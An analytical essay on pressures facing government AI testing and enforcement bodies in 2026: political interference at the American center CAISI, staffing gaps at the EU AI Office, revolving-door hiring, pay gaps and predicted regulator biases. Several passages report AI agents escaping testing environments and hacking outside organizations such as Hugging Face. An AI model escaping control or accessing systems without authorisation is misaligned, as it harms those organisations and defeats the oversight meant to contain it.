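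American courts set some limits on this pressure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Considerations in Member Involvement in Executive Agency Actions* (2025) explains. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the food company Pillsbury to sell some businesses. While the case was pending, senators had questioned the commission's chairman and staff about it and told them they were wrong. The court held that the appearance of bias was enough to throw out the order, because the agency was acting like a judge. In a later case about Alaskan land claims, a single letter from a subcommittee chairman to the secretary of the interior was enough to create that appearance. Courts allow much more pressure on agencies when they write rules that apply to everyone.

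These cases mainly help companies and people harmed by an agency's decision. An AI company could rely on them to challenge a fine. But if pressure from Congress led a testing body to soften a report, a court would usually have no binding decision to overturn.

### Hostile hearings and morale

Hearings also affect staff who never testify. One study matched 11,407 oversight hearings from 1999 to 2011 with surveys of employees at 82 agencies. Software scored how friendly or hostile committee members sounded in their opening statements. In the year after an agency faced more hearings than usual, its staff reported less control over their work and lower job satisfaction. The effect was stronger when the hearings were hostile, and it reversed when they were very friendly, but few hearings were that friendly.

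Congressional hearings have a fairly small effect on morale. About 80 additional mildly hostile hearings would reduce an agency's sense of autonomy by one standard deviation. Only the largest agencies see increases on that scale. The Defense Department, for example, had 23 hearings in its quietest year and 129 in its busiest.

The comparison adjusts for how much the *Washington Post* wrote about each agency and in what tone, since scandals could cause both hearings and low morale. The comparison cannot show why hearings hurt morale. Staff may resent the hours spent preparing, dislike seeing their leaders shamed in public, or start to think of their work as partisan. More than 90 committees and subcommittees have some authority over the Department of Homeland Security, and officials there have complained that preparing for hearings leaves them less time for their jobs.

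### Who leaves when the president changes

A president influences career officials mostly through the appointees who manage them. In 2017 Interior Secretary Ryan Zinke complained that 30 percent of his department's staff were "not loyal to the flag," and he moved scores of its most experienced executives to less desirable posts. A scientist who had worked on adapting to climate change described being sent to an accounting office. Colleagues notice such reassignments, which an appointee can make without dismissing anyone.

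*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) measured how often a change of president drives career staff out. It covers 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*. Most employees left at nearly the same rate as before, but senior career officials left more often, especially when a new president's politics clashed with their agency's, as when a Republican took over a liberal agency. In some agencies, political factors raised senior departures by 30.9 percent over the first three years, so if 10 in 100 senior officials would normally have left, about 13 did.

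Bolton and his coauthors explain this with a model in which an official cares about her pay and about how far the agency's policy is from the one she would choose. The policy is a mixture of her preference and the president's, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that hers receives. If *d* is the distance between the two preferences, her dissatisfaction with the policy is proportional to

(1 − *α*)²*d*².

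Suppose *d* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, so her dissatisfaction is 0.25. If an election brings in a president whose views are twice as far from hers, her dissatisfaction rises to 1. If the new appointees also stop inviting her to meetings and *α* falls to 0.1, it rises to 3.24.

Disagreement can also be a reason to stay. If the official left but still cared about the policy, she would have no influence on it and her dissatisfaction would be 4. Staying would reduce this by 3 if she kept her influence, but by only 0.76 if the appointees had shut her out. So an official who disagrees with the president may stay until she loses her influence.

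Survey evidence fits that reasoning. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) uses a large survey from 2007 and 2008 to show that federal executives were more likely to plan to leave when senior officials in their agency had little influence over policy. Plans to leave are weaker evidence than departures, because many people who plan to leave never do.

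Bolton and colleagues found suggestive evidence that when senior posts fall vacant after an election, executives one level down stay longer in the hope of promotion. That hope gives them a reason to please the new leadership, although the records don't show whether they acted on it. Departures can also change an agency's decisions. If the officials most opposed to a president leave, decisions can move toward the president's views without anyone changing their mind.

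*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, combined personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data and found that turnover followed elections among political appointees but not in the civil service. This is compatible with the findings above, because senior executives are a tiny part of the civil service and Bolton and colleagues also found little change in agency workforces as a whole. Both studies' records end before 2025, when the second Trump administration cut the career workforce much faster than in any transition they cover.

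### Effort and expertise among those who stay

Since most career officials stay when the president changes, many work for leaders they disagree with. To study how this affects their work, Spenkuch and his coauthors followed procurement officers, who manage government contracts, as changes of president moved them between the president's side and the opposing one. Cost overruns were larger when the officer and the president were on opposing sides, by about 8 percent of the average overrun. Because the study compares each officer with herself, differences in ability cannot easily explain the gap. The economists attribute it to lower motivation.

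Officials may also stop building their expertise. In a survey of federal executives, Richardson, in *Politicization and Expertise*, found that civil servants who disagreed with their political appointees were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and did less to develop their expertise. The survey cannot fully establish which came first, because someone who has already lost interest in the job may be quicker to blame politics. But it is plausible that politicization discourages expertise, since learning a difficult subject takes years and is worthwhile only if someone will listen to the expert.

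Leaders who punish disagreement also hear less bad news. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* describes a chilling effect on accurate but unwelcome information. This effect matters most at an agency whose main product is information.

Similar evidence comes from Israel, where the government tried to curb the Supreme Court and replace ministries' legal advisers with political appointees. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) combines a survey of career civil servants with interviews and a focus group. Those who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave and less inclined to speak up or work hard. Many expected it to increase political interference and reduce their own influence. Those who saw no threat reacted less, so the same policy can drive out some officials and leave others in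 place.

Departures also depend on people's other job options. Bertelli and Lewis found that executives with good outside options were more likely to plan to leave, unless they had invested heavily in knowledge useful only at their agency. A preliminary model by Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2011) similarly distinguishes agencies whose expertise is valuable to private employers from those whose expertise is not. Where private employers pay more, the people who stay at the agency tend to be those who care about its work. If politicians then take away their influence over that work, even they have less reason to stay.

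By analogy, staff who test frontier models for a government should be among the quickest to leave, since AI companies can usually pay them more. Bolton and colleagues found large effects only among senior officials, but the American testing center is small and has few layers between staff and political leaders, so the effects could reach junior evaluators there too.

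## What has happened so far to the people who oversee AI companies?

The American testing center, CAISI, lost two directors within four months in 2026 and stopped publishing its research. At the European AI Office, two of the most important technical posts stood empty for well over a year. So far, the documented pressure on these bodies has come mainly from politicians and the job market. There is much less evidence of companies pressuring individual officials.

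### How the American center lost its directors

Elizabeth Kelly became the center's first director in February 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Under Kelly, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. That month the institute's parent agency, NIST, faced job cuts. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which typically lasts for a federal employee's first year and makes dismissal easier. Fortune (2025) therefore warned that the cuts might end the institute.

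The institute survived, but with a new name and purpose. When it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Staff whose job was to look for dangers in new models would have had little doubt about their new superior's view of regulation.

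In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the center. He was gone within days, and accounts of how it happened differ. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else, and a department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. ABC News also reported that the center hired and then fired him.

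The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring it a "supply chain risk." No official has publicly confirmed that Burns lost the post because of this. But a general worry about conflicts of interest doesn't explain the change of mind very well. The worry would be reasonable, since a director fresh from Anthropic would have overseen tests of Anthropic and its rivals. However, the department knew Burns's work history when it chose him, and the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once worked at OpenAI.

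If the reports are right, Burns seems to have lost a post because of a past employer, and politicians rather than a company imposed the penalty. Research on the revolving door has mostly ignored this kind of career pressure and focused on what officials hope to get from a future employer.

The new director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Bennet's description of his career includes no work involving a frontier AI company. Fall resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but an official there said it had always meant the appointment to be temporary. The department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

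In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. But two of the articles he cited for this predate Fall's departure. One is from early June, and the other still refers to Fall as the center's lead. Fall may have been pushed out, but the letter doesn't show it.

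Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that there still wasn't one.

### Why the test reports stopped

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first released only to a limited group of organizations to look for security flaws.

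The worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, but it is a weaker reason to withhold summaries. In July the center and its British counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which concluded that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Publishing that finding alerts users to the risk without helping attackers much. It was also an exception to the pause during its first two months, although it concerned a foreign company.

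The pause was also part of a dispute over which agency should test AI models. The executive order, signed on June 2, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

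Members of both parties objected by letter, a clear case of fire-alarm oversight. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Khanna wrote in August and demanded an explanation by September 1.

Both letters relied heavily on rivalry with China. Budd praised the center for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan called for the center to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and, where appropriate, publish its findings. Reports about American models have fewer obvious defenders in Congress, since the companies that make them have little reason to want their faults published. The letters did not bring the reports back, and ABC News reported in November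 that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Evaluators whose reports stay secret have less to show other researchers or future employers, and few people besides their superiors and the companies they test can judge their work.

Those superiors may now include the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to find out who requested what.

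### The Mythos decision

CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on one of the government's strongest actions against an AI company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Officials also briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities.

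According to Transformer, however, the decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI "czar" David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. According to an Axios article that Willison (2026) summarized, personality clashes caused the shutdown. Fall's role was to hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

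Much of this comes from unnamed sources who had reasons to blame one another. But in every account, the people who tested the model did not decide what happened to it, and no account describes anyone asking an evaluator to change a finding. Officials with more power decided on other grounds, so a company would have gained more by lobbying the White House than by winning over the testers.

### Officials who joined AI companies

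Several people who shaped government policy on AI now work for the companies it affects. Elizabeth Kelly, the closest of them to a regulator in the usual sense, became head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic after leaving the US AI Safety Institute, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

Dean Ball advised the White House's science and technology office on AI and was a main author of the AI Action Plan. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Ball would lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies and governments. Ball reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

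Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group, which advised the state on how to regulate the most advanced models. He became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and later left the trust to join the company. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, advised British prime minister Boris Johnson on AI, science and technology. Johnson left office the year before Britain set up its AI testing institute.

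Ball, Cuéllar and Graham gave policy advice rather than examining companies. Each evaluator's report covers one developer's model, so a researcher can in principle look for favoritism by comparing an evaluator's reports on different companies. A policy adviser's work usually affects the whole industry at once, so there may be no rival that was treated worse to compare against. Advisers also have something different to offer an employer, mainly knowledge of how officials think and whom to call.

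In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated the center's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI's agreement therefore reflects a plan that Ball, now an OpenAI executive, helped to write while in government. This doesn't mean that Ball negotiated the agreement or wrote the plan with OpenAI in mind.

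Taking a job at a company does not show that an official favored it while in office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could look for leniency across about a million patent applications, but Kelly's record offers no comparable set of decisions. The institute reached testing agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and only Anthropic hired Kelly, the institute's former director. A company might want to hire her for many reasons, including her knowledge of how governments test AI.

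Kelly's move could still influence the center's other staff, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, because they can see that its first director went to a company the center tests. They can learn little from one case about what kind of official such companies want, and nothing about whether leniency helps an official get hired.

### AI company staff who joined the government

Governments have deliberately recruited from AI companies. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the British and American institutes both treated hiring people with experience at frontier AI companies as a measure of their performance. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience combined.

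Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, previously worked at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Simon Möller went from Google to the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. There is a strong case for hiring such people, because someone who has trained large models knows where a developer's explanation is likely to be incomplete. The American center is small but has a reputation for having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

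The risk is that these recruits see problems the way their old colleagues do. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found a bias of that kind among SEC staff who had come from industry. No one has done a similar study of AI evaluators, and the SEC's reviews of company filings are only loosely similar to testing a model. A former employee may instead be harder on her old company, especially if she left because of its safety record.

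Some people move between public bodies. At least two members of the EU's AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved in the opposite direction. An evaluator who hopes to work at another testing body has a reason to be thorough, because that employer would have no stake in whether a particular model passes. But there are few such bodies, and some limit whom they can hire. The AI Office, for instance, requires its staff to be EU citizens.

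### The pay gap

NIST (2025) advertised a job as an AI research scientist at the center for $120,579 to $195,200 a year. Two months later, NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) offered up to $197,200. The official notice for an applied systems job used a fast-track hiring procedure for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates."

Job postings at the EU's AI Office in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. The British institute can pay more than ordinary civil service jobs. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million a year, and that a few packages are worth hundreds of millions.

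A company offering $1 million would pay about five times the American center's maximum and about eight times the top of the AI Office's range. That gap is much wider than the one between patent examiners and new patent attorneys, and closer to the one between federal prosecutors and partners at top law firms.

These comparisons are rough. The company figure includes shares as well as salary, and it describes sought-after technical staff, who may not do the same work as a government evaluator. A company's policy or legal staff may earn far less. The public salaries leave out benefits such as pensions. Even so, half the company figure would still be more than twice the center's top salary.

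The pay gap also affects who takes the public job. Someone who could earn $1 million and accepts $190,000 probably cares a lot about the work, and may be harder to tempt than an average official. Or she may see a few years in government as a way to raise her value to industry before returning. The two would look the same when hired, and the difference would show only in where they worked next and how they had treated that employer while in government.

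The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, mostly to enforce the AI Act. The Commission may delay or cancel the hiring, depending on its budget. Each contract runs for one year at first, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Short contracts let the office bring in specialists quickly, but recruits will have to think about their next job early, because they will need another post within six years. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts.

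### Empty posts in Brussels

The EU's AI Office opened in June 2024 without a head for its safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. The post stayed vacant until December 2025, when it went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked in digital policy for two decades (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The office also needed a lead scientific adviser to guide its testing of general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission was still recruiting in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the post was still empty at the end of that year. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, by August 2026. The safety unit had no head until four months after companies' duties under the AI Act began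 to apply. The damage was limited because the Commission could not yet enforce those duties.

Besides the pay and the citizenship rule, political pressure to balance staff among the EU's 27 nationalities makes these vacancies hard to fill, and hiring takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. An AI company that wants the same person can move faster and pay more, so it can weaken a regulator just by hiring normally, without pushing anyone out.

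The two units that enforce the act had 71 staff between them in August 2026, and planned recruitment would bring them to about 111. Two members of the European Parliament have pressed for stronger oversight. Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200 staff, and Piotr Müller asked, after news about Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The Commission answered that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

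British officials have had more stability. The institute had around 250 employees by August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. It too has had an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, says it grew fast because it was designed to avoid much of the civil service's bureaucracy.

### What companies have asked for

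In June 2026, days before news of the publishing pause, OpenAI called for strengthening CAISI, its American examiner, and asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This was the clearest public request from an AI company about the center. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million this year, $5 million of it from a loan.

OpenAI's request for a bigger budget for the center fits poorly with a simple theory of capture, in which firms want weak regulators. OpenAI may sincerely want competent testing. It may also prefer one expert examiner to several less expert ones, or to classified tests run by intelligence agencies. The request also posed little risk to the company, because a bigger budget would not give the center power to stop a release. The public record doesn't show which of these motives mattered.

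Business leaders can also influence the government's view of AI risks by advising it. In March 2026 the White House named Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to the president's council of science advisers, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). President Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks, so the head of a company that builds advanced models sits on the body that will assess them. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, had just completed a White House job limited to 130 days.

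The AI industry is divided, however. In July, Sacks opposed restrictions on Chinese models, arguing that the restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly." A regulator who restricted Chinese models would please some American companies and annoy others, so it is hard to say which decision would count as regulatory capture.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The reason is not public. A company could have asked for the removal, a political appointee who disliked the agreements could have asked for it, or the reason may have been more routine.

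Companies also control part of what the public learns about testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, their published safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found nothing new or reported its findings privately, or the companies may have left them out. Since the center no longer publishes, outsiders have no second account to compare with the companies'.

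## How are AI regulators likely to behave under pressure?

Predictions about AI evaluators are based on analogies with patent examiners, securities lawyers and other officials. How those officials responded to the prospect of an outside job depended mostly on how many employers wanted to hire them, whether employers knew which official had made a decision, what skills employers paid for, and which mistakes outsiders could see.

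### How AI regulators' circumstances compare

Most former regulators have a wide choice of employers. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers 12,869 companies, more than half of which had someone in a top post who had once worked for one of 187 government agencies. A technical evaluator of frontier models has far fewer potential employers. Suppose that half of the evaluators who leave a testing body join AI companies, split evenly among four of them. An evaluator who leaves then has a 12.5 percent chance of joining the company whose model she was testing. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, toughness stopped benefiting the regulator once that chance passed 10 percent. Lawyers and managers at the same agency can work in many industries, so this pressure should fall mainly on the technical staff.

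An AI company probably knows which government evaluator tested its model. Patent examiners sign their letters, whereas NIST credits its evaluations to its testing center as a whole. But evaluators need a company's help to get access to an unreleased model, and the engineers who provide it will usually learn who ran which test. This is bad for the public, because the company can remember a lenient evaluator while other employers cannot see that a strict one did good work.

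Working in teams may reduce the problem. Muehlenbachs and Cohen, in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement*, studied inspectors who fly by helicopter to offshore oil platforms. Agencies may send bigger teams to worse platforms, so the study used changes in flying conditions, which affect team size but should not affect platform safety. An additional inspector led to more severe sanctions. Sanctions also became more severe after an inspection office closed, which left inspectors less familiar with the platforms they visited. AI testing bodies use teams, which should make them stricter, but the same few people return to the same few companies at every major release.

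The human capital effect also depends on which part of strictness an employer will pay for. AI companies employ people to attack their own models before release, so an evaluator who finds a vulnerability the company missed has shown a skill it needs. Recommending a delay or publishing the finding shows no further skill and costs the company money. The effect should therefore make evaluators test thoroughly but report their findings discreetly.

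Enforcement lawyers have a different job market. In *The Revolving Door In Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, tracked staff who left the two American antitrust agencies. More than half of the departing merger and competition attorneys joined large corporate law firms, and almost half of the economists went to consulting firms or to companies that grow by mergers, including Amazon, Facebook and Apple. A similar market is forming around European AI law. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), the lawyer Mätzler drew lessons for companies from letters the Office had sent in August. Companies don't need defense lawyers against a body that cannot punish them, so testers without legal powers have no comparable reason to build a reputation for toughness.

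Regulators still have an incentive to be lenient, because companies dispute false alarms at once, while missed dangers are less visible. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Even these incidents exposed no official who had cleared a dangerous model, because both happened during the companies' own tests. If a testing body keeps its findings secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it missed a danger, reported it or never looked.

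### What a five-point change in the chance of a job is worth

The pay gap makes even a small change in an official's job prospects valuable. Suppose that one decision changes her chance of an offer from an AI company by *k*, that she would stay there for *Y* years, and that the company pays *C* a year against *S* in her public post. Suppose also that she would give up *m* a year to keep working for the public. The change is then worth

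*k* × *Y* × (*C* − *S* − *m*),

or nothing if *m* is larger than the pay gap, because she would turn the offer down.

The center's advertised maximum was just under $200,000, and packages for sought-after technical staff at the top companies can exceed $1 million, a gap of about $800,000 a year. If the decision changes her chance of being hired by five percentage points and she would stay at the company for three years, it is worth 0.05 × 3 × $800,000, or $120,000. The five points and three years are assumptions, and the estimate places no value on public service and ignores tax and the wait before she is paid. A promotion that raised her public salary by $15,000 a year would bring in $45,000 over the same three years, so five extra points on her chance of getting it are worth only $2,250.

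The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company would pay her $400,000, the five points are worth $30,000, or two-thirds as much as a guaranteed promotion. If the company would pay $1 million but she values public service at $300,000 a year, the five points are worth $75,000.

A single decision probably changes an evaluator's chances of getting the $1 million job by less than five percentage points. The more accurate credit analysts in Kempf's study had an advantage of about five points in getting bank jobs, but it came from their whole record of ratings. If one finding changes the evaluator's chances by half a point, that change is worth $12,000 to her, which is still as much as a 27-point increase in her chance of promotion.

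The calculation gives the size of the incentive but not whether it favors leniency or strictness, since a company that values rigor would reward a strict finding by the same amount. Outside job offers should also affect how regulators respond to political pressure. An evaluator whom companies are eager to hire has little to fear from dismissal, so she can more easily defy her superiors, but she has more to gain by pleasing the companies. A policy officer with few outside offers is in the opposite position. This reasoning is wrong if the most sought-after specialists give in to politicians as readily as everyone else.

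### What testers, enforcers and agency heads will probably do

Testers without legal powers have reason to word an ambiguous result mildly, because the company might hire them and controls their access to its next model. They also depend on politicians. The British institute exists by ministerial decision, not by law, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The paper still rates the institute's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes evaluation reports. These reports let other employers judge the testers' work, so British testers are likely to report somewhat more severely than American ones on the same model.

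When officials decide whether to delay a release, much depends on what happens if they do nothing. President Trump's June 2026 order lets the government test a model for up to 30 days before its general release, if the developer agrees. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over fears that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). At the FDA, putting off a difficult decision is in effect strict, because a drug stays off the market until someone approves it. An AI evaluator who calls her results preliminary and lets the 30 days run out is in effect being lenient, because the company may then release the model. Companies might still wait for fear of angering the government, which would hide some of this leniency.

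Agency heads decide what to publish, and the American center's choices already look lopsided. The center has continued to publish since June 2026, and NIST lists evaluations of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second of which came out in August, as well as new guidance on testing methods. But since April 2026, every evaluation of a named model on the list has concerned a Chinese one. Critical reports on Chinese models please Congress and embarrass no American company. Another, more innocent reason is that Chinese developers often release their models for anyone to download, so the center can test them without negotiating access or confidentiality.

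*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) presents a model in which users decide whether to trust an AI system partly from the regulator's reputation, which the model assumes everyone can see. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) does not make that assumption and adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators and tell the public what they find. This research suggests that a strict testing body gains no reputation from reports that neither the public nor commentators can read. Both papers model the regulator as a single player, so neither shows how individual officials' ambitions affect its choices.

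Enforcers will probably treat a company differently once a case is public. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist law firms had been tough in the cases they filed, whereas federal prosecutors who later went into private practice had been lenient mostly before any charges. By analogy, European officials are likely to be demanding in formal proceedings and more flexible in the structured dialogue that can come first. Fines are also risky while the law is untested. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers already argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers companies' internal tests. An official who recommends the first large fine and loses in court has made a very visible mistake, a risk the official can avoid by accepting binding commitments from the company instead.

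| Decision | Likely bias | Main evidence | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a test result (testers) | Thorough testing, but mild wording of ambiguous results, especially about a likely employer | Patent examiners, credit analysts | Low to moderate | Evaluators who join a company had reported on it as severely as their colleagues did |
| Delaying a release (agency heads, on testers' advice) | Against delay | Utility commissioners; the 30-day limit described by the Brennan Center | Moderate | Testers often ask for more time when there has been no recent incident, and companies wait |
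| Publishing a report (agency heads) | Against reports on domestic companies, in favor of reports on foreign rivals | The evaluations listed by NIST | Moderate in the US, low elsewhere | The center regularly publishes critical reports on American models |
| Opening an investigation (enforcers) | Toward companies in the news and away from quieter problems | The SEC's options-backdating cases | Moderate | Most cases start from routine monitoring |
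| Imposing a fine (political heads, on enforcers' advice) | Toward negotiated commitments, with fines only in strong cases | SEC lawyers, federal prosecutors | Low | The Commission fines a company early in a legally doubtful case |

The confidence ratings are judgments. Confidence is relatively high for investigations because the pattern doesn't depend on anyone wanting another job. It is lower for flagging test results because that prediction depends on evaluators being more like patent examiners than like the credit analysts, whose employers mostly rewarded accuracy.

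### What changes after a serious incident

A serious incident makes a missed danger as visible as a needless delay, at least for a while, so officials are likely to become stricter. Evidence from mining suggests that they will concentrate on the company involved. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) covers American mines from 2000 to 2014. It found that federal inspections increased at a mine after someone died there. It found no sign that inspectors paid more attention to other mines in the same state after an accident that killed at least five people.

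Those other mines became much safer anyway. In the second year after a disaster, their rate of fatal accidents was 80 percent lower than average and their rate of less severe accidents was 18 percent lower, while output per hour worked fell by 11 percent. The owners apparently feared the cost of another accident even without extra inspections. Mines with a death received additional inspections and then had fewer minor accidents, but no significant change in severe ones. If AI companies react as the mine owners did, a large incident at one company may improve safety at its competitors more than the regulator's response improves safety at that company.

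Europe's first case only partly fits this pattern. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His comments appear in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them.

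According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office judged these insufficient, as Constantin noted. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Office's response was broader than the mine inspectors'. However, the Office had spent a year preparing for its enforcement powers and would probably have sent some requests even without an incident.

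*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) makes a related prediction from a game model of regulators, AI companies and users. More regulators choose to regulate when inaction would do more damage to their reputations, and fewer do when regulating takes more resources. An incident increases the damage from inaction but doesn't reduce the resources needed, so an understaffed regulator may open cases it struggles to finish.

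In the United States, the incidents have not so far strengthened the testers. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The plan may have had other causes, but it suggests that when testers cannot act on their own findings, an incident leads politicians to take a closer interest in the decisions.

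These observations support two predictions. First, formal inquiries should jump within months of a serious incident, mostly about the company and type of danger involved, and fall back within a year or two. This prediction is wrong if inquiries stay high, or if officials spread them across companies according to risk. Second, testers' reports should become more severe, but only about the kind of danger that caused the incident. If they become more severe about everything, officials have probably learned something general about AI risk and are not just avoiding the mistake everyone is watching for.

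### What changes when a company falls out of favor

Theories of regulatory capture barely cover regulators that punish companies for political reasons. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this the inverse of capture and warns that a body with power over frontier companies could retaliate against those that lose political favor. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a federal judge concluded that labeling the company a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The Commerce Department later ordered that foreign users be blocked from Anthropic's models, apparently after another company reported a loophole in the models' safeguards. Allies of the administration have denied that the Pentagon dispute played a part in the order.

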